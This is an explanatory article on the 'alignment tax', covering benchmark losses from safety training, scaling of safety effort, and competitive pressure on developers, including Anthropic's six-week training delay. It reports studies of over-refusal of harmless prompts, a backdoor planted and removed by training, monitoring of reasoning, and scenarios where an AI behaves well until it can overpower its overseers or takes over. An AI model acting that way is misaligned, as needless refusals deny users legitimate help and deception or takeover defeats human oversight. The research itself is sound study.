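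Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI safety tax dynamics*, tentatively places the peak for AI at mild to moderate superintelligence. He thinks systems about as smart as humans would struggle to build up their own power or hide inside an AI company. He expects that by the time much stronger systems exist, earlier ones will have worked out most of the general theory of alignment. During the dangerous middle period, AI might also automate capabilities research well before safety research, which would raise the required tax. He suspects this order is likely because progress in capabilities is easier to measure.

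He lists serial time among the things his model leaves out. Some safety work may have to wait until a certain level of capability exists, and some may need time for thought. The conversion from cost to time also leaves out serial time.

### Measured losses in reasoning models

Most experiments measure the performance tax. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as a pretrained model's score on a general set of tests minus its score after safety training. Early experiments found a mild tax. According to Canale's summary in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), Askell and colleagues (2021) found that large models lost little ability when a prompt steered them towards good behaviour. Ouyang and colleagues (2022), who built InstructGPT, saw losses on some public language tests and greatly reduced them by mixing pretraining data back into the training.

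Larger losses appeared in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) further trained a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. One version of the data, DirectRefusal, gave a short fixed thought before each refusal, while the other, SafeChain, gave long reasoning. They tested the model on mathematics and science questions and counted how often it gave harmful answers to 1,000 new harmful prompts.

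| Model | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| With SafeChain added | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| With DirectRefusal added | 32.5% | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal made the model almost harmless but left it less accurate than it had been before reasoning training. The safety training took only ten minutes on eight processors, so in Leike's terms the time and compute were trivial, but the performance tax was about half of the model's accuracy.

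A performance tax doesn't guarantee a gain in safety. When Huang and colleagues applied SafeChain to another reasoning model, LIMO32B, its accuracy on the science questions fell from 49.5% to 41.4%, while its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

They concluded that the trade-off seemed unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training, but later work has nearly removed the loss on such tests. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, train on safety and reasoning problems together. At each step they compute two gradients, the directions in which to adjust the model to improve its safety and its reasoning. If the safety gradient *s* points partly against the reasoning gradient *r*, so that their inner product is negative, they remove the conflicting part:

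*s*′ = *s* − (⟨*s*, *r*⟩ / ‖*r*‖²) *r*.

For example, if *r* = (1, 0) and *s* = (−1, 2), the inner product is −1 and the corrected gradient is (0, 2). The update still improves safety but no longer worsens reasoning. This holds only approximately, because the calculation leaves out effects that grow with the square of the step size, and only for the kinds of reasoning in the training problems.

On a model with 7 billion parameters, the average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8, while the average on five general tests fell from 65.5 to 64.8. On a 14-billion-parameter model, the general average rose from 73.4 to 73.8. That gain is too small to mean much, because one extra correct answer on the 30-question AIME exam accounts for more than the whole increase. A version with 671 billion parameters lost 1.3 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

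### Losses that ordinary benchmarks miss

Sun and colleagues also tested prompts that look dangerous but are harmless. The original 7-billion-parameter model wrongly refused 4.7% of them. After safety training it refused 47.7%, and extra training on harmless prompts reduced this only to 22.3%. The near-zero loss on general tests was apparently measured on the version that refused 47.7%, because its scores on two safety tests match those in the main results. Refusing a customer's legitimate question about poisons is also part of the alignment tax, but a mathematics exam could not detect it.

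Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, point out that ordinary harmless questions rarely trigger a model's safety behaviour, so they used 1,800 prompts in six languages that look sensitive but are harmless. For each of four large models, they made an unaligned counterpart by removing the internal direction associated with refusal. Another model then judged whether the original or its unaligned counterpart gave the more helpful answer. They measure the alignment tax in each language as the share of comparisons that the unaligned model wins.

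This cost was generally higher in other languages than in English. On two of the three sets of prompts, refusals explained little of it, because the aligned models answered but gave less usable or less complete information. One model, Qwen3, had a low cost in some languages only because its safety training had little effect there. The win rate measures how often the aligned answer is worse, but not by how much. The unaligned counterparts keep the rest of their training, including the parts that made them helpful, so the experiment measures only the part of alignment's cost that comes from caution.

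Reading a model's reasoning is another safety measure whose effect on performance is uncertain. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found only a weak and variable link between a small model's capability and how well its written reasoning reveals its thinking. Training on instruction-following made one model easy to monitor but considerably worse at its tasks.

### How the cost grows with the model

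Canale measured something closer to the development tax. He modeled the effort needed to reach a fixed safety target as *B*(*N*) = *aN*^α, where *N* is the size of the model. If α is below 1, the effort grows more slowly than the model. Researchers can therefore test Christiano's idea of a shrinking share by estimating α.

Canale reanalysed public data, using a preregistered method, to calculate how much adversarial training it took to limit attacks on text classifiers to a success rate of at most 10%. The classifiers ranged from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. The scaling exponent was 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78), and the adversarial training required fell from about 0.3% of pretraining compute for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. The small models followed a slower training schedule, which may have exaggerated this decline.

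He then trained his own language models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The exponent was −0.05 for correcting false answers and 0.48 for correcting statements such as those expressing a wish for power. For sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whatever view a user states, the exponent was 0.89, but the estimate was too uncertain to classify. The first two results are less reassuring for the largest models, where the local exponents rose towards 1.

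Canale also planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. Between 128 and 256 training examples removed the behaviour at every model size he tested when the defender knew the trigger, but it remained after 4,096 examples at four of the five sizes when the defender didn't. The effort needed to correct a model can therefore depend much more on whether developers know what is wrong than on the model's size. Canale makes no claim about frontier models, and he measured the effort of correcting finished models, not of building aligned ones.

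### Whether the tax can be negative

Alignment training can also improve a model. Leike reports that people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion, because a purely pretrained model isn't trained to help. On this comparison the performance tax is strongly negative. He adds that the result does not account for content restrictions, which may carry their own tax. Canale, summarizing earlier work, reports an "alignment bonus" on some tests for models with 13 and 52 billion parameters, but a loss of ability in models below about 10 billion. Under Sun and colleagues' definition, any such bonus would count as a tax of zero.

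Steven Byrnes, who works on AGI safety, argued in 2021 that some trade-off between safety and capability is nevertheless unavoidable. Developers will always have ways to make an AGI more capable but less safe, such as letting it act without waiting for human approval, giving it money and unrestricted internet access, or shortening testing before release. Byrnes grants that some testing helps capability, since a team needs to know how its system behaves, but past a certain point more testing takes staff and computers away from building the next system.

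Both views can be right because they use different baselines. Suppose a pretrained model has a usefulness score of 100, training it to be helpful raises the score to 150, and requiring human approval for its actions lowers it to 140. The tax is −40 compared with the pretrained model, but 10 compared with a rival that has the same training and doesn't require approval. Any sensible competitor would train its model to be helpful, so the second figure measures a developer's incentive to cut corners.

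Byrnes's examples make it very likely that some temptation of this kind will remain, but they don't show that it will be large. Better alignment could reduce it, since developers can more safely give money and internet access to a system they have good reason to trust. For existing models, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation and safety, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together without assuming that improving one must reduce the other.

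### Benchmark losses and the development-time thesis

Yudkowsky's development-time thesis is about how long two projects take. These experiments don't test it, because they compare two models from the same project and usually measure the difference in their scores. Huang and colleagues' model lost 31 points after ten minutes of training, while a model that took three extra years to align might lose none.

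The time needed to recover the lost points wouldn't measure Yudkowsky's delay either. It would cover only the repair of an existing model with a known method, while his delay includes the work of making a method reliable enough to use. The experiments also deal mostly with refusals of harmful requests, which researchers can test as often as they like. A model that keeps its score after learning to refuse is weak evidence about the untestable situations Yudkowsky has in mind.

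A direct test would compare when a careful project and an otherwise similar reckless one finished. Leike's figure of nine months for GPT-3, later three, is the closest of these measurements, but he had no reckless project to compare it with.

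## Lowering or paying the tax when developers compete

A developer that accepts a higher alignment tax than its rivals may fall behind them. In Arbital's *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, Christiano considers how much of a disadvantage people could manage. Technical work narrows the efficiency gap between safe and unsafe systems, and coordination has to make up for the rest. He draws a similar distinction in his 2019 talk between reducing the tax and paying it.

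He measures a system's efficiency by comparing its cost with that of the cheapest system that can do the same task. A system with 90% efficiency costs about 11% more than the cheapest one, and one with 10% efficiency costs ten times as much. He measures safety by the share of a system's output that its user can expect to capture, with the rest going to other ends.

These two measures show why someone might knowingly choose an unsafe system. Suppose a safe system produces 60 units of output, all for its user, while an unsafe one produces 100 and its user gets 70. A company that cares only about its own returns will choose the unsafe system, and the other 30 units will go to purposes that no person chose.

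### How large a gap society can handle

Christiano thinks society has a good chance of handling a 10% gap in efficiency but is pretty unlikely to handle a tenfold one. His main reason is that the advantage compounds if people reinvest what their systems earn, so a growing share of the world's resources goes to the more productive systems. He estimates that a tenfold productivity advantage in today's economy would multiply the relative influence of unsafe investments by 30 to 1,000 in a decade. The lower figure compares unsafe investments with average economic growth, and the higher one compares them with the returns on other capital.

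A simple formula gives roughly the same range. If ordinary investments grow at a continuous rate *r* and unsafe ones grow *k* times as fast, the ratio between them increases over *t* years by a factor of

*e*^((*k* − 1)*rt*).

If unsafe systems are ten times as productive (*k* = 10), their relative influence grows about 30-fold in ten years at a rate of 3.8%, and about 1,000-fold at 7.7%. Unsafe investments that start at 1% of the total would end the decade at between 23% and 91%. If unsafe systems are only 10% more productive (*k* = 1.1), their relative influence rises by 4 to 8% in a decade, which would give governments time to notice and respond. The formula assumes that owners reinvest everything and never run out of good investments, so the larger figures are probably too high.

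The kind of coordination needed also depends on the efficiency gap between safe and unsafe systems. Christiano expects researchers to prefer projects that they think benefit humanity, which puts unsafe projects at a slight disadvantage and could offset a small gap without any law. For a modest gap, he thinks regulation in the most efficient jurisdictions might be enough. If unsafe systems were many times more efficient, countries would have to work together to block them, and he would be surprised if international coordination were strong enough.

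Christiano concludes that raising safe systems from 10% to 90% efficiency is worth more than raising them from 1% to 10%. Suppose society has a 2% chance of coping if safe systems are 1% efficient, a 10% chance if they are 10% efficient and a 70% chance if they are 90% efficient. Going from 1% to 10% efficiency adds 8 percentage points to the chance of success, while going from 10% to 90% adds 60. He doesn't think researchers need to reach 100%, which makes the essay more lenient than his test of a shrinking share.

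The 10% and tenfold figures are guesses about politics, and he gives no estimate for cost differences between the two, such as when a safe system costs twice as much as an unsafe one.

### When time is the cost that matters

Christiano makes an exception for very fast progress, in which AI goes from unimportant to far beyond human ability in days or weeks. The first developer might then take over the world before anyone else could catch up. If its system is ten times less efficient than it could have been, the takeover might take ten weeks instead of one. That delay is tolerable unless a rival is close behind. So if progress is this fast, developers may only need to raise the efficiency of safe systems from 0.001% to 10%.

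Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, separates the ways in which an aligned system can fall short of its rivals. A performance-competitive system does its tasks about as well as they do. A cost-competitive one is about as cheap to build and run. A date-competitive one is ready as soon as they are, or not much later. He describes three scenarios, without saying that they are the most likely ones, to show that the importance of each kind varies:

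- In a sudden takeoff, one AI system improves so quickly that whoever controls it gains a decisive advantage. A project that finishes 100 days after its rival loses, even if its system costs half as much and can do twice as much.
- In a gradual takeover of the economy, billions of AGI agents come to do most of the work over several decades. The most popular designs shape the future, so cost and performance matter and dates hardly do.
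- In a long political struggle between powerful factions, the side with the most capable AI advisers tends to win, even if those advisers are expensive.

The best way to lower the tax therefore depends on the scenario. Kokotajlo thought that training the most advanced AIs to have human values would probably be slow to get right but would then sacrifice little performance, which would suit a gradual takeover. He expected that training AIs to imitate people and then scaling them up would be ready sooner but would cost more and perform worse. Those drawbacks would matter less in a sudden takeoff. He called these judgments "hot takes".

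These distinctions help explain why Yudkowsky counted time and Christiano counted efficiency. Christiano wrote that he did not think the very fast scenario was likely, and in a slower one an aligned system has to compete on cost and performance for years. Yudkowsky's 2017 comparison seems closer to a sudden takeoff, judging by his example, in which the reckless project can let its AI improve itself and ends with an unlimited superintelligence. But he was also making a claim about project schedules, which are naturally measured in time at any speed of takeoff.

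According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Christiano said in November 2026 that AI was on course for very rapid progress very soon and that AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months, and he called for a pause. If he is right, a delay of a few months matters far more than it would with the gradual progress he mostly had in mind in his essay.

### The delay a leader can afford

If a race is decided by who finishes first, a developer that alone takes on the alignment tax can still win only if the remaining delay is shorter than its lead in time over its nearest rival. Time already spent on alignment doesn't count, because the current lead already reflects it.

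A slow system can also use up the lead. Suppose a developer is 12 weeks ahead of a rival and spends 4 weeks on alignment. If its system then needs 10 weeks to do what the rival's could do in one, the developer finishes in week 14 and the rival in week 13.

Estimates suggest that current leads are short. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in November 2026 that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). Jake Sullivan, a former US National Security Adviser, put the American lead over China at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). Dan Wang put it at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America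 and China*.

The lead over China also roughly indicates the gap between closed models and open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In July 2026, Chris McGuire said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was the best open-weight model and probably the most capable Chinese one. Moonshot claimed Kimi K3 was comparable to the best available American models, which would make the gap much smaller.

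Under Yudkowsky's thesis, aligning an AI delays a project by half the time a reckless project would take, with a maximum delay of two years. A developer with a lead of up to a year would therefore lose it if the reckless project took more than twice as long as the lead.

| Leader's lead | The thesis's minimum delay exceeds it if the reckless project takes more than |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 months |
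| 6 months | 1 year |
| 9 months | 18 months |
| 12 months | 2 years |

If the thesis is true, hardly any leading developer could accept the whole delay alone and stay ahead. Amodei says Anthropic has been at work for six years. The minimum delay for a project of that length is two years, at least twice as long as any of these leads, though a company might already have taken some of that delay. A lead could more easily cover the delay for a single model that takes a few months to build, but Yudkowsky was comparing whole projects.

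A country may be able to delay longer than these leads suggest without falling behind. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the real American advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI compute. He expects extra compute to speed up progress more as AI does more of the research, so the United States could slow down for a while and still stay ahead. This advantage is less helpful to one American company competing with another. Parrack also considers the possibility that export controls on chips fail.

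### How much Christiano expected developers to pay

On 11 December 2022, Christiano discussed these questions with Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture. Christiano guessed that alignment would receive 5 to 50% of total investment, depending on how severe the risks looked. If they looked significant but fairly subtle, he expected concern about them to cause a delay of 3 to 6 months. In his median bad case, he expected 1 to 2 years. He thought longer delays would be hard for institutional, political and social reasons.

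Alfour agreed with the estimates of delay, partly because the companies then at the forefront were worried about the risks. But he expected alignment to receive only 1 to 5% of investment, and he doubted that time and money would produce results. He argued that funders struggle to tell good alignment research from bad, and that outsiders can't easily distinguish alignment spending from public relations. He also thought researchers would get too little feedback on whether abstract ideas about alignment were right. Christiano disagreed because he thought researchers could reproduce many of the relevant failures in the laboratory and measure whether a remedy worked.

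These forecasts allow little time compared with Yudkowsky's threshold. A delay of 3 to 6 months is enough only for a reckless project of 6 to 12 months. Even in Christiano's median bad case, only the top of his range reaches the two years that the thesis requires for projects of four years or more. If Alfour is right, developers could take all of that time and still not have an aligned system.

Christiano and Alfour also disagreed about what would persuade companies to slow down. Christiano expected alarming evidence to persuade them, such as tests in which an AI behaves well until it is smart enough to overpower its overseer. Alfour doubted that companies would find laboratory results compelling, and he thought an AI outside the laboratory would not misbehave until it had enough power to succeed.

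### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic provided a real case in November 2026, when Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. Amodei wanted the time mainly to improve the security of the model's weights (its parameters) and its alignment, and said that no safety or security incident had caused the delay. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

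Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are close together. If a company is three months ahead, six weeks is about half its lead.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gave a much smaller figure. The model from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where he works, suggests that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. He thinks this is a slight underestimate.

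Lifland estimates that starting one training run six weeks later delays dangerous AI by only 2 to 3 days, or about 5 to 7% of the six weeks. His estimate assumes that research continues during the delay. Anthropic's researchers can still improve their methods and use existing models to help them, so a run that starts in January can benefit from what they learned in December.

The group estimates that delays that slow the research itself have much larger effects. Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving later models, and Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes capping capabilities research at 15% of compute.

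| Measure | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Starting one pretraining run six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |
| Waiting 14 days with each new model | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later |
| Waiting 60 to 90 days with each new model | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 months later |
| Capping capabilities research at 15% of compute from January 2027 | The intelligence explosion starts about a year later |

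A two-week wait has a larger effect than a six-week delay because developers repeat it with every new model. Even so, research never stops completely. Gould and Bostock (2026) explain in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that researchers continue during each wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Their result doesn't independently support the AI Futures Project's model because they used that model too.

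The small estimate makes the delay look less damaging to Anthropic, since the company loses much less than six weeks of progress. Customers may still have to wait six weeks longer for the next model, which could reduce sales. The estimate also doesn't measure how much safer that model will be. Six weeks of work that prevents someone from stealing the weights is worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same date.

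Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reported that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Dozens of its technical staff had already left capabilities work for alignment, security and the prevention of misuse, and over 100 others, including some senior leaders of capabilities research, were now doing the same. Lifland's 2 to 3 days covers only the late start of the training run, and losing that many researchers could slow capabilities more.

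A developer can also choose what to give up for safety research. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a company that divides its compute between capabilities research, safety research and customers. Taking compute for safety from capabilities research delays new capabilities, while taking it from customers reduces service instead. In one version of the model, taking it from customers early on cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. But the model covers only compute that is already committed, and a real company that serves its customers badly may earn less money to buy more compute.

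### Whether to pay alone

The main argument against one developer paying the tax alone is that a less careful developer may take the lead. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing AI progress across the whole frontier.

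A commenter under StanislavKrym's post illustrated the argument with numbers. Suppose a company thinks things have an 80% chance of going well if it builds advanced AI quickly, and a 60% chance if a rival does. By those estimates, stopping would lower the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points.

This is a stronger argument against stopping than against a short delay. Suppose a delay would raise the company's own chance of success from 80% to 85%, but carries a probability *p* of letting the rival take the lead. The delay is worthwhile if

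0.85(1 − *p*) + 0.60*p* > 0.80,

which means that *p* must be below 20%. A six-week delay by a company three months ahead might well pass this test, while a two-year delay almost certainly would not. The result depends heavily on how much worse the company thinks its rival would be, and every company has an incentive to think well of itself.

Amodei argues for acting first because other companies copy good practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Anthropic publishes safety methods that others can use, and he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He says that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If rivals copy a delay, the first company to delay loses little of its lead. But his evidence comes from recruitment, and a practice that attracts staff is much easier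 to copy than one that delays a company's main product.

Amodei accepts that this strategy involves a tension, because a leading company has more influence over the others but also speeds up the field by staying in the lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race towards superintelligence as well as a race to the top, and that it could set an example from second place.

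Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day the delay was announced, ABC News reported, so investors did not obviously punish the company for it. But one day's trading is weak evidence, especially for a company that had gone public less than two weeks earlier, and the rise may have had other causes.

Amodei and Lifland disagree most about how much time alignment needs. Amodei wrote in September that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He regards a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and raced ahead, he would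 have the United States resume, but only as fast as it needed to avoid losing.
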